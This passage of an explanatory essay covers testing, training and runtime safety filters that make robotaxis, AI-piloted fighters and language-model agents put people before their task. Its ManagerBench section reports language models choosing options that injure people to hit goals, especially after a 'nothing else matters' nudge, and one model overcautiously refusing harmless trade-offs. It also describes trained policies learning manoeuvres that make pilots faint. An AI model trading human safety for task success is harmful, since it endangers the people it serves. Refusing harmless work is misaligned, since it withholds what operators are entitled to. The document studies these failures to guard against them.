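The measure can omit injured riders. In July 2026, a car struck a pedestrian in Los Angeles, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo vehicle. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* cites Waymo's report to the government, which lists a serious injury to the pedestrian, a moderate injury to one rider and a minor injury to another. Waymo's method counts this as one crash with a serious injury and does not show the two injured riders.

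Empty cars complicate the comparison further. Of the 64 Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 had nobody inside. Of the crashes with empty cars, 19 per cent involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45 per cent of those with occupied cars. Part of the drop in injuries therefore comes from having fewer people aboard, which benefits the public but does not make the ride safer for a passenger.

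The best available measure of rider safety is how often the Waymo's own airbags fire, which is 95 per cent less often than in human-driven cars. But airbags often do not fire when a car is hit from behind, and Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions. Waymo had 88 rear-end collisions with injuries, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers. Of the 78 serious crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, 48 involved another vehicle hitting a Waymo from behind, so riders' neck injuries have probably fallen by less than the headline figures.

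Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its car, because police records of human crashes work the same way. This makes the comparison with human drivers fair, but it leaves out the pickup truck that fell from US 101 and any rider hurt by hard braking without a crash. It also leaves out test drivers, since the mileage covers only cars with nobody at the wheel. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026) lists test drivers' braking injuries alongside crashes, but without the miles needed to calculate a rate.

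This is a serious gap in testing whether the occupants come first, because a company could reduce its crash rate by making its cars brake harder and more often, and any resulting sprains would not count against it. Companies could close the gap by publishing every injury riders report, with or without a collision, and the number of stops per thousand trips with deceleration above 3 m/s².

### Testing the ranking itself

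A low accident rate also does not show how a car would behave when safety conflicts with its task. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, at drop-off time. It had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB and Understanding AI. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. A human driver might well have hit the child harder, but it is unclear whether the software would have approached more slowly if a longer trip had cost the company nothing.

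Testers can examine this directly by building pairs of situations that differ only in the cost to the task. Let r(s, c) be the risk to people that the car accepts in situation s when protecting them costs the task c. If safety comes first, then

r(s, c₂) ≤ r(s, c₁) whenever c₂ > c₁

The car must not accept more risk when protecting its occupants interferes more with its task. Testers can measure this without waiting for collisions by comparing the car's speed, the gap it leaves and when it starts to brake.

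| Situation, identical in both runs | Low cost to the task | High cost to the task | What must not weaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A child stands between parked cars | The rider is on time | The rider is about to miss a flight | Low speed and a wide gap |
| A school bus has its stop arm out | No other bookings | Three riders are waiting for the car | Staying stopped until the signals are off |
| The rider has unfastened their seat belt | A delay costs nothing | A delay triggers a refund | Waiting until the rider is belted |
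| One sensor fails near a safe lay-by | The fare is $8 | The fare is $90 | Stopping in the lay-by |

When testers make protecting the occupants more disruptive to the system's task, they must keep the danger the same. If they add a queue of traffic behind the car, hard braking becomes more likely to cause a rear-end collision, and a gentler response may be right. Late arrivals, refunds and waiting customers disrupt the task without creating this problem.

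Tests also have to cover a wide range of costs. In the earlier example of the broken-down lorry, a planner that values a life at $10 million waits when the delay costs 50 cents but overtakes once it costs more than $9. A test that raised the cost only to $5 would miss this. A planner with a risk threshold may legitimately change its behaviour as costs change while the risk stays below that threshold, so testers should check that the risk never exceeds the threshold, however high the cost of delay.

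Each pair needs many runs, with the same simulated weather, sensor noise and traffic in both versions. Suppose that in 1,000 paired runs, the car yields to a pedestrian in both versions 960 times and in neither version 10 times. In 25 paired runs it yields only when yielding hinders its task slightly, and in five only when yielding hinders its task a lot. The car therefore yields 98.5 per cent of the time when the hindrance is small and 96.5 per cent when it is large. If the size of the hindrance made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 25 to five in this direction would happen about once in 6,000 tests. Few of the failures to yield would end in a collision, so the accident rate might not reveal the problem for years.

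The method works for other machines too. The simulator used for insulin pumps could repeat the same fall in glucose while varying the reward for staying near the target. Test pilots can push an automated fighter towards its limits in flight.

A car can pass a test because its software receives no information about fares or lateness. But the company may already have tuned that software for faster trips. Testers should also run the same situations on each new release and compare the results with the previous one. If the new version finishes trips sooner but drives closer to children, the company has traded safety for speed, even if the planner's stated ranking puts safety first.

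Paired tests do not show that protection is good enough, because a car that always drives past schools at 40 mph would pass. They also cover only the situations that testers include. But they need far fewer runs than a test of the accident rate. If 3,000 randomly chosen pairs show no weakening of protection, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it happens in fewer than one such pair in 1,000.

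## Training a policy to put people before the task

If paired tests show that a trained policy protects people less when protecting them interferes more with the task, its designers usually have to retrain it. They first have to decide how training will represent harm to the people aboard. They can give harm a penalty that is weighed against task performance, set a limit on harm, or rank avoiding it above everything else.

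### How a penalty gets outbid

The simplest method is to subtract points from the reward whenever the policy hurts someone. Suppose an automated fighter makes ten decisions a second, earns 1 point for each decision at which it is behind its opponent, and loses 100 points if the pilot passes out, which also ends the simulated fight. A gentler turn earns no points, while a hard turn puts the fighter behind its opponent at once, and the pilot passes out 9.1 seconds later, the average in the centrifuge data.

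The hard turn gains 91 points and loses 100, so it looks like a bad choice. But training normally makes later rewards and penalties count for less. If γ is 0.99, the totals become

gain = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 60
loss = 100 × 0.99⁹¹ ≈ 40

and training pushes the policy towards the turn that makes the pilot pass out.

Raising the penalty to 200 fixes this, because the loss becomes 80. Suppose the designers later add 200 points for shooting the opponent down, and the hard turn makes that possible just before the pilot faints. The gain rises to about 140, so the policy chooses the hard turn again. Because the policy weighs the penalty against its rewards, the designers have to check the penalty against every reward they add and every opportunity the simulator might offer.

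An enormous penalty is harder for task rewards to outweigh, but it may teach the policy to avoid fighting altogether. A rare loss of a billion points also makes the scores so erratic that it is hard to train the policy to do anything else.

### A limit on average harm

Designers can also keep harm out of the reward and limit it separately. The standard model for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states a system can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for harm at each step (c₀, c₁ and so on) and a limit d. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest total reward J(π) among those that satisfy

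C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a price λ but lets the training program set it. The program looks for

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)]

and after each batch of simulated trips it adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

where η controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit is 0.01 per trip, λ is 5 and η is 100. If a batch averages 0.05, the price rises by 4 to 9, which pushes the policy to be more careful. If the next batch averages 0.005, the price falls by 0.5.

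This solves the problem of the extra 200 points, because the penalty per unit of harm keeps rising until the policy stops breaking the limit. But the penalty rises only after harm has exceeded the limit, so the policy may break it many times during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not with someone aboard. Once harm is below the limit, the penalty falls, possibly to zero, and further training does little to make the policy safer. If the designers set d too loosely, they will probably get a policy that causes as much harm as d allows.

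### The worst trips

A limit on the average also ignores how severe each harm is. Compare two policies over 1,000 trips:

| Policy | Harm in 1,000 trips | Average cost per trip | Average cost of the worst 0.1% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One harm of cost 10 | 0.01 | 10 |
| B | Ten harms of cost 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

If a cost of 1 represents a sprain and 10 a broken neck, most riders would prefer policy B. A limit on the average cost of all trips would not separate the policies, but a limit of 5 on the average cost of the worst 0.1 per cent of trips allows B and rules out A. Statisticians call this second average the conditional value at risk. In 2017, Yinlam Chow and colleagues published a way to train policies under such a limit.

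They also covered a simpler limit, on value at risk, which restricts how often the cost may exceed some level. This limit is less useful for protecting occupants. If no more than 0.1 per cent of trips may have a cost above 5, policy A passes, and it would still pass if its one harm had a cost of 10,000.

Limits on the worst trips need a lot of data. Policy A has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 simulated trips without hurting anyone, which would make it look perfectly safe. These limits also do little to make deaths rarer if designers count only deaths as harm. As long as fewer than one trip in 1,000 is fatal, the average harm in the worst 0.1 per cent of trips is 1,000 times the overall average, so limiting it is equivalent to limiting the overall average.

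### Learning a strict order

A policy can also learn a lexicographic order, like the one that some planners compute. Zoltán Gábor and colleagues published an early method in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to neural networks and modern training methods. Their definition narrows down the possible policies one aim at a time:

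Π₁ = all policies within ε₁ of the best possible score on aim 1
Π₂ = all policies in Π₁ within ε₂ of the best score that any of them achieves on aim 2

and so on, where each ε is a small tolerance. If aim 1 is safety, the task can decide only between policies that are almost equally safe.

One of their methods applies this to each action. The policy estimates separately how well each action will serve each aim. It discards any action whose estimated safety is more than a tolerance τ below that of the safest action, then picks the remaining action that is best for the task. Another method uses the Lagrangian, but sets the safety limit at the best score reached in training, minus a tolerance, so designers don't need to know in advance how safe the system can be. In ordinary constrained training, they have to guess the limit, and if they make it too strict, no policy can meet it.

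Skalse and colleagues proved that their methods reach the right order under certain conditions. For the action-by-action method, τ has to be smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which nobody could verify for a real aircraft. With a larger τ, the final policy's safety score can fall short of the best possible by up to

τ / (1 − γ)

If τ is a one-in-a-million chance of death and γ is 0.999, the shortfall could reach one in 1,000, because small permitted risks add up, as they do in a planner.

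The team compared their methods with three constrained ones on three small simulated tasks. In one, the policy had to cross a grid to reach a goal without entering unsafe squares. One lexicographic method was the safest but earned no reward. Two others were about as safe as the better constrained methods and earned more reward.

In another task, a car had to cross a junction in dense traffic. Every method had about as many collisions as a car acting at random, but the policies still learned to earn more reward for reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since a policy that cannot improve on its first aim can at least improve on its second. For a passenger this is a bad result, because safety was ranked first and did not improve. Designers should therefore require a minimum level of safety before release as well as a ranking.

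These methods do not guarantee safety during training, so the policy has to learn in a simulator. C(π) is an average over the situations in that simulator, and a policy that meets its limit there may break it elsewhere. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that insulin-dosing policies often broke their safety limits on simulated patients not used in training.

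### Trained pilots in the X-62A

Trained policies have already flown with people aboard the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software could control it. *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the US military's research agency DARPA, describes the first flights, which took place in December 2022 and used policies from four developers. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), DARPA's programme for automated dogfighting. A safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong.

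The programme had made 21 flights by September 2023, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. That month the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, though the Air Force has not disclosed who won. The X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

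The developers tried to train the policies to follow many of the safety rules. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes the Defense Department's list, which includes staying within the aircraft's flight limits, avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and following the rules for combat training. Shield AI, one of the developers, lists flying below 10,000 feet and flying within 1,000 feet of another aircraft among the conditions for breaking off a fight in *Autonomy for the World*.

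Before a live flight, Shield AI expected its policy to win more than 90 per cent of the fights in which it was attacking and die in fewer than 10 per cent of those in which it was defending. The company also measured how smoothly the policy flew and how it used g, but it gives no targets for smoothness or for the g that the crew might have to endure.

Other limits came from outside the policy. The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approached one, the system disengaged the experimental controller, steadied the aircraft and gave control to the safety pilot. Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* adds that the original flight computer stayed in place and could also disconnect the test software if it detected unsafe commands. Johns Hopkins APL built the software that linked the policies to the aircraft, which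 also included training rules and safety procedures.

TWZ reports that the policies broke none of the training rules, and Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. These results show that the whole arrangement worked, but they are weaker evidence about the policies on their own, because neither article mentions how often the automatic trips activated.

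### Changing the software overnight

Aerospace America reports that engineers often rewrote the software overnight and uploaded it while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical changes over the 21 flights.

That is an excellent way to find and fix problems, but it makes the safety record hard to interpret. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without a violation would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of a violation was below about 13 per cent per flight, and no single version flew nearly that many times. The engineers could experiment with the policies because the safety trips stayed the same. The trips dated from the late 1990s, and the 2022 upgrade that let the aircraft carry trained policies did not change them.

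The trips still relied on a safety pilot to take over, and a pilot who had fainted in a hard turn could not have done so.

### What simulation had missed

In simulation, the policies consistently beat human pilots. But the simulator had no rule about how "not to break the airplane", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, so a policy could win by overloading the airframe. The team had to add the aircraft's structural limits before live flights began. Those limits protect the pilot only if a person can withstand at least as much load as the limits allow.

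Live flights exposed other problems. Shield AI's test pilots found that the company's policy closed in on its opponent too aggressively when about to fire. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied closing speed to distance, and engineers added it to the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately. Although the rule could be stated in a sentence, the engineers still had to retrain the policy and check that it had learned the rule.

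The clearest example of a policy that didn't account for the people aboard comes from a project called Have Remy. In autumn 2025, students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew against simulated missiles, using at least five policies that Lockheed Martin had trained to dodge them. James Wang, an engineer who rode in the front seat, told Aerospace America that one flight was "extremely nauseating". To turn left, a pilot would normally have rolled left and pulled, but the policy rolled right and pushed, which produced negative g and left the crew floating out of their seats.

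Pushing the nose down may have been a good way to dodge the missile. Training will not favour the turn that people tolerate better unless the designers reward it. Belted pilots can cope with a brief push, but on the Qantas A330 a similar manoeuvre threw unbelted passengers into the ceiling.

Have Remy's developers had varied the conditions in simulation so that real flight would fall within the range the policies had trained on. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points in flight and says the policies' skills transferred well to the real aircraft. The team also tested software that checks whether a policy is behaving as it did in simulation. This check can catch a policy that flies differently in the air, but it would miss one that had already learned in simulation to fly in a way that lifts the crew out of their seats.

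### From the Gripen E to ordinary F-16s

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Sweden tested Centaur, a trained policy from the German company Helsing, on three flights of a Saab Gripen E, a fighter already in production. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* reports that on the third flight it faced a crewed Gripen D at long range. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the test pilot to fire simulated weapons. According to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*, Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, and the tests included changed mission parameters and missing data. Three flights are far too few to estimate how often Centaur would endanger its pilot.

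The X-62A's early tests were also fairly limited, with no real sensors and no uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot. The Air Force added a real sensor in April 2026. Lockheed Martin reports in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) that policies intercepted a live T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights, using an infrared sensor to track it. Real sensors can give false readings, which simulated target data can leave out.

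The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that a parallel set of tests tried "enhanced safety rules" to keep a policy within user-set limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a safety filter that the Test Pilot School flew on the same aircraft in 2024, with a human pilot. Developers are therefore still adding outside limits as the policies improve.

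DARPA (2026) announced in July 2026 that a policy was flying a converted F-16 from the regular fleet. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot change between human and automatic control with a switch. Like the X-62A's safety trips, the switch relies on the pilot being conscious. The next stage is to test several policies together in long-range fights between groups of aircraft.

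### Language models that choose for an operator

Companies also use language models as agents that make decisions on an operator's behalf. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models put people before their assigned goal. Each scenario gives the model a goal, a measure of success and two options. In one scenario, the model manages a farm, and the option that meets its target causes minor injuries to some workers. The scenarios add pressure by describing the harm as rare and hard to trace, or by mentioning that competitors already accept it.

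In 1,428 scenarios, the option that achieves the goal harms people. In the 1,012 control scenarios, it damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A model that ranks people above the task, and the task above furniture, should do well on both sets. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is low if either is low.

| Model | Avoids harming people | Pursues the goal when only objects suffer | Combined score | Avoids harming people after a "nudge" |
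|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 | 1% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 59 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 | 90% |

The nudge was an instruction to achieve the goal because "nothing else matters". It almost eliminated Gemini's protection of people but had much less effect on GPT-5 and Claude.

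The combined score is a poor measure of whether a model puts people first. Gemini has the best score, although it failed to choose the harmless option in 44 per cent of the scenarios involving people. Claude protected people most often, but it also protected the furniture 87 per cent of the time. It may have avoided any option described as damaging rather than ranked people above the task.

When Simhi and colleagues asked models which option was more harmful, the models' ratings broadly matched people's. Qwen-3-8B judged the harmful options most severely but avoided them least often. Teaching a model to identify harm is therefore not enough to make it avoid harm.

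Simhi and colleagues also varied the benefit of the harmful option. GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models chose it more often when it improved performance by 50 per cent rather than 10. Paired tests are designed to detect this weakening, which suggests that these models trade harm off against performance. The choices of GPT-5 and Claude hardly changed. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores are not reliable estimates for current systems.

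Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), is closer to physical machines. A model receives a description of a situation, sometimes with an image, and must judge whether a robot should carry out a particular instruction. The researchers compare the model's answers with people's judgements. They also test whether the answers improve when the model receives a "constitution", a set of written rules for the robot. One example is Isaac Asimov's three laws, which rank preventing harm to humans above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival.

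### What written choices show about a machine

These tests measure what a model chooses when the text already describes the situation. ManagerBench states what share of people the harmful option will affect. A car's controller has to estimate that from sensor data, often in a fraction of a second, and a car that puts people first can still hit someone it fails to detect. ManagerBench also offers only two options, whereas a car can often slow down or wait.

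A written choice is better evidence about a language model that gives a machine its instructions. Such a model might choose a destination for a sick rider, or tell a car whether a school bus has its signals on. An operator's reminder about punctuality could affect the rider's safety much as the nudge affected the answers in ManagerBench.

Testers could check whether a model puts people before the task by having it dispatch simulated robotaxis. In half of the runs, they would tell it that only arriving on time matters. They could then count how often it sends a rider with chest pain on to the office instead of to a hospital.

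## Limiting a trained policy while it runs

Even a policy carefully trained to protect people may issue a dangerous command in a situation that its training did not cover. A safety filter can correct the command before it reaches the machine.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School has flown such a filter, called Guardrails, on the X-62A. Andrew Singletary and colleagues describe their filter's flights in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*.

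### Slowing down near a limit

Many safety filters use a control barrier function. Engineers write a function h(x) of the machine's state x (its position, speed, angle and so on) that is positive inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a minimum altitude, h is the aircraft's height above that floor. The filter then requires

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. The aircraft may approach the floor, but it has to slow its descent as it gets closer. If α is 0.1 per second, it may sink at 100 feet per second when it is 1,000 feet above the floor, at 10 feet per second when it is 100 feet above, and not at all when it reaches the floor. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a filter of this type usually picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller asked for.

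The filter fails if no permitted command exists, for example when a jet is diving too steeply to pull up before it reaches its minimum altitude. The filter therefore has to keep the aircraft inside its safe set, the states from which it can still stay within its limits. Working out that set in advance for every combination of speed, angle and position is impractical for a system as complicated as an aircraft.

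### The backup manoeuvre and the blend

Guardrails avoids that calculation by keeping a backup manoeuvre ready, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. It simulates what would happen over the next T seconds if the aircraft began the turn now.
2. It finds the smallest value of h along that path. If there are several limits, h is the margin to whichever is closest.
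3. It checks that the aircraft would have completed the turn by the end.
4. It blends the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks.

Steps 2 and 3 produce a single number,

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_T), smallest h(x_θ) for θ from 0 to T }

where x_θ is the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup, and h_b is zero or more once the turn is complete. If h_I is at least zero, the backup still works. The blended command is

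u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, h_I))

where β sets how close to the limit the filter starts to have a noticeable effect. Suppose β is 0.01 per foot, the pilot pushes the nose down by commanding 0.5 g, and the backup would command 1.2 g:

| Smallest margin if the backup began now | Weight on the backup | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 0.7% | 0.50 g |
| 100 ft | 37% | 0.76 g |
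| 20 ft | 82% | 1.07 g |
| 0 ft | 100% | 1.20 g |

When the margin reaches zero, the aircraft flies the backup alone, which by definition keeps it within its limits. Singletary and colleagues use this to prove that the aircraft never leaves the set of states from which the backup works. The proof holds for any pilot or policy, but only if the real aircraft behaves like the simulated one.

The limit on g-force, the one that most directly protects the pilot's body, is simpler and doesn't use the blend. In the simulated aircraft, the load factor follows the command with a short lag and never overshoots it, so Guardrails just cuts off any command above the maximum or below the minimum.

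### A pilot told to break the limits

Between 9 and 20 September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 tests over five flights and deliberately tried to break the limits.

In the load-factor test, Guardrails kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot tried to pull far more. The upper limit is below the 4.7 g that Whinnery and Forster give as the minimum threshold for passing out, although a few of their subjects passed out at lower loads. The lower limit would have ruled out the negative g that lifted the Have Remy crew out of their seats.

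In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. In another test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible boundary around the permitted area. The filter banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary, then held it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the other side.

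The hardest tests combined all three limits. In one, the pilot turned towards the geofence while descending to the floor, then pulled back hard. Guardrails let the aircraft climb away but held the commanded load to 4 g.

Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes. Even if they are right, 14 successes are only enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in such tests is below about 19 per cent. The flights also exposed three flaws.

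The measured load factor exceeded its limits by a fraction of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the simulated ones. This overshoot hardly matters at 4 g but could matter at a limit close to what the pilot can stand. Designers can allow for it by setting the command limit slightly lower.

Near the floor, the aircraft bobbed as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The team could have reduced this by giving the backup more weight, but chose to preserve the pilot's authority. Designers have less reason to preserve a trained policy's authority, so they could probably give the backup more weight.

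Guardrails also intervened at the floor much earlier than necessary, which would interfere with low flying. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by waiting until almost the last moment to intervene.

Most importantly, Guardrails supervised a human pilot in all of these flights, not a trained policy. A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding test of the filter, but the pilot understood what the filter was doing and took over from it at the end of one test. A policy may respond very differently when the aircraft stops following its commands, and these flights did not test that.

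### A safe distance on the road

A car's filter also has to account for what other drivers might do. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly and taking care where visibility is poor.

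For a car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst permitted behaviour: the front car brakes at B, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b. If the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake by at least b, after its response time, until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

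The value of b depends on who is aboard. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, ρ is half a second, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s²:

| Braking the rear car relies on (b) | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 8 m/s², roughly full braking | 9 m |
| 4 m/s², the EU's target for safe stops | 23 m |
| 2.4 m/s², the normal EU limit with standing passengers | 41 m |

A shuttle can protect standing passengers by keeping a long enough gap that it can brake gently, but the gap can disappear if another vehicle cuts in. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the braking the rules require may be "quite harsh" in terms of comfort.

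The proof that the rear car never hits the front one holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B. Designers could set B to infinity, but the car would then have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. With b, the rear car's braking, at 4 m/s², the required gap would grow from 23 metres to 35. The Mobileye researchers think regulators should set these values, since they determine what a car may assume about other people.

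RSS is designed to stop a car causing accidents, which does not always protect its occupants. Its designers considered requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, but this could conflict with the need to brake for a car ahead. They left the requirement out so that software can check each pair of cars separately. A checker using only the following-distance rule would brake for the car ahead even if a lorry were close behind. If the lorry then hit the car, the lorry driver would be responsible, but the car's occupants could still be hurt.

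### Checkers beside learned driving models

An end-to-end driving model is a trained policy that turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Several companies now run a separate checker alongside such a model.

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) explains that the company combines learned models with RSS because the core safety principles do not need to be learned. NVIDIA pairs its Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks, according to its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026) describes the arrangement NVIDIA presented in September 2026, in which a conventional planner and a learned model each propose a path and an arbitration layer chooses between them. The car has an alternative when the learned path is bad, but its safety depends on the arbitration layer choosing correctly.

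Waymo's design is harder to classify. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. But Waymo calls the layer "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. If learned parts make the final decision, engineers lose much of the benefit of a checker simple enough to analyse.

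The layer has not prevented every serious mistake either. Waymo described it in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), but its cars were still passing stopped school buses in 2026. A checker can enforce the law on school buses only if it detects that the bus's signals are on.

Researchers have also added rules to existing models. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes five rules, some taken from RSS, that each limit the throttle, brakes or steering. The rules raised task success by 15 per cent without retraining the model. This suggests that protection need not make the system worse at its task, since a car that crashes does not complete its trip.

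*ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a filter that checks the car's proposed motion against tracked objects and the space that lidar (a laser sensor) shows is occupied. The lidar check can stop a car for something the software can't identify. The filter also carries over obligations, such as stopping at a stop sign, from one step to the next. A similar memory might help keep cars that have stopped for a school bus from moving off too soon.

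### The case for relying on the model

Wayve, a British company that sells an end-to-end driving system to carmakers, thinks hand-written safety rules can make a car less safe. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Shirouzu of Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted. He argued that human drivers stay safe because they become more cautious when they don't know what will happen next. Wayve's model produces a map of safe paths as it drives.

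In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says that combining rules with a learned system often gives "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost. But he also says that a company cannot add data and hope the model's errors disappear, and that the design itself has to be safe.

Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company dropped its separate hand-built modules partly because "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A network trained on human driving can learn trade-offs that nobody has written down, but it can also learn bad habits.

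Badrinarayanan's objection is strong against a ban on driving through closed gates, as the Waymo on the San Diego trolley tracks showed. It is weak against a rule about stopping distance, which applies equally to a pedestrian, a sofa or something no engineer has thought of, as long as the sensors detect it. Designers can therefore prevent the model from overriding physical limits and give it more freedom over minor traffic rules.

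Waymo argues that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety standard at its scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour a company with its head start. Neither side has published a comparison of injury rates for the same model with and without a checker, which would be much better evidence than either argument.

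### Errors in what the filter measures

A filter calculates its margin from sensor readings, so an error in the readings makes the margin wrong. If the altimeter reads 300 feet too high, Guardrails could hold the aircraft 300 feet below the floor without detecting anything wrong. RSS cannot keep a car away from a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. The five-rule guard is particularly vulnerable because it gets its information about the scene from the model it is checking.

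Mobileye's approach is to use separate sensing systems. If two systems each miss a danger once in 32,000 hours, and do so independently, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Engineers could measure each system's rate with roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving. But the failures may not be independent, because heavy fog could blind both systems at once.

Another approach is to estimate the error and add it to the margin. In 2020 Sarah Dean and colleagues published a barrier function that must hold for every state consistent with an imperfect measurement. For example, if a camera's distance estimates can be wrong by up to two metres, the filter treats every obstacle as two metres closer. Their method kept a simulated Segway within its limits despite errors in the position estimated from camera images. In 2021 Ryan Cosner and colleagues combined the idea with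 backup manoeuvres and tested it on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

Engineers still have to find out how large the errors can be. In conformal prediction, they collect errors on data not used in training. If they sort 999 such errors by size and the 990th is 0.8 metres, a new error from the same conditions has at least a 99 per cent chance of being 0.8 metres or less. In 2023 Lars Lindemann and colleagues used this method in a driving simulator to plan around pedestrians whose movements a neural network predicted.

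A 99 per cent guarantee is weak for a car that checks its surroundings ten times a second. If the errors were independent, one would exceed the margin about every ten seconds. The guarantee also fails in conditions unlike those in the data, such as the first snow of the year.

The filter's model of the machine can be wrong too. Guardrails treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Engineers can add a margin for such errors, but a larger margin makes the filter step in earlier.

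### Harms that nobody wrote down

In some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly. None of the limits covered airspeed, and the filter's model did not predict changes in airspeed, so the filter could keep the aircraft inside the geofence while the aircraft slowed down. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

Engineers can easily write that kind of limit once they know they need it, but it is much harder to write a function for a passenger who is about to be sick or a stretcher patient whose dressing has come loose. Such harms may be obvious in a camera image but not match any simple combination of speed and position.

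Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy (2025) tried learning the safety function from images instead. They trained a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and a classifier that recognises failures in the world model's internal representation. Their filter steered a real robot arm away from actions that would have spilled the contents of a bag, both when a trained policy controlled the arm and when a person did.

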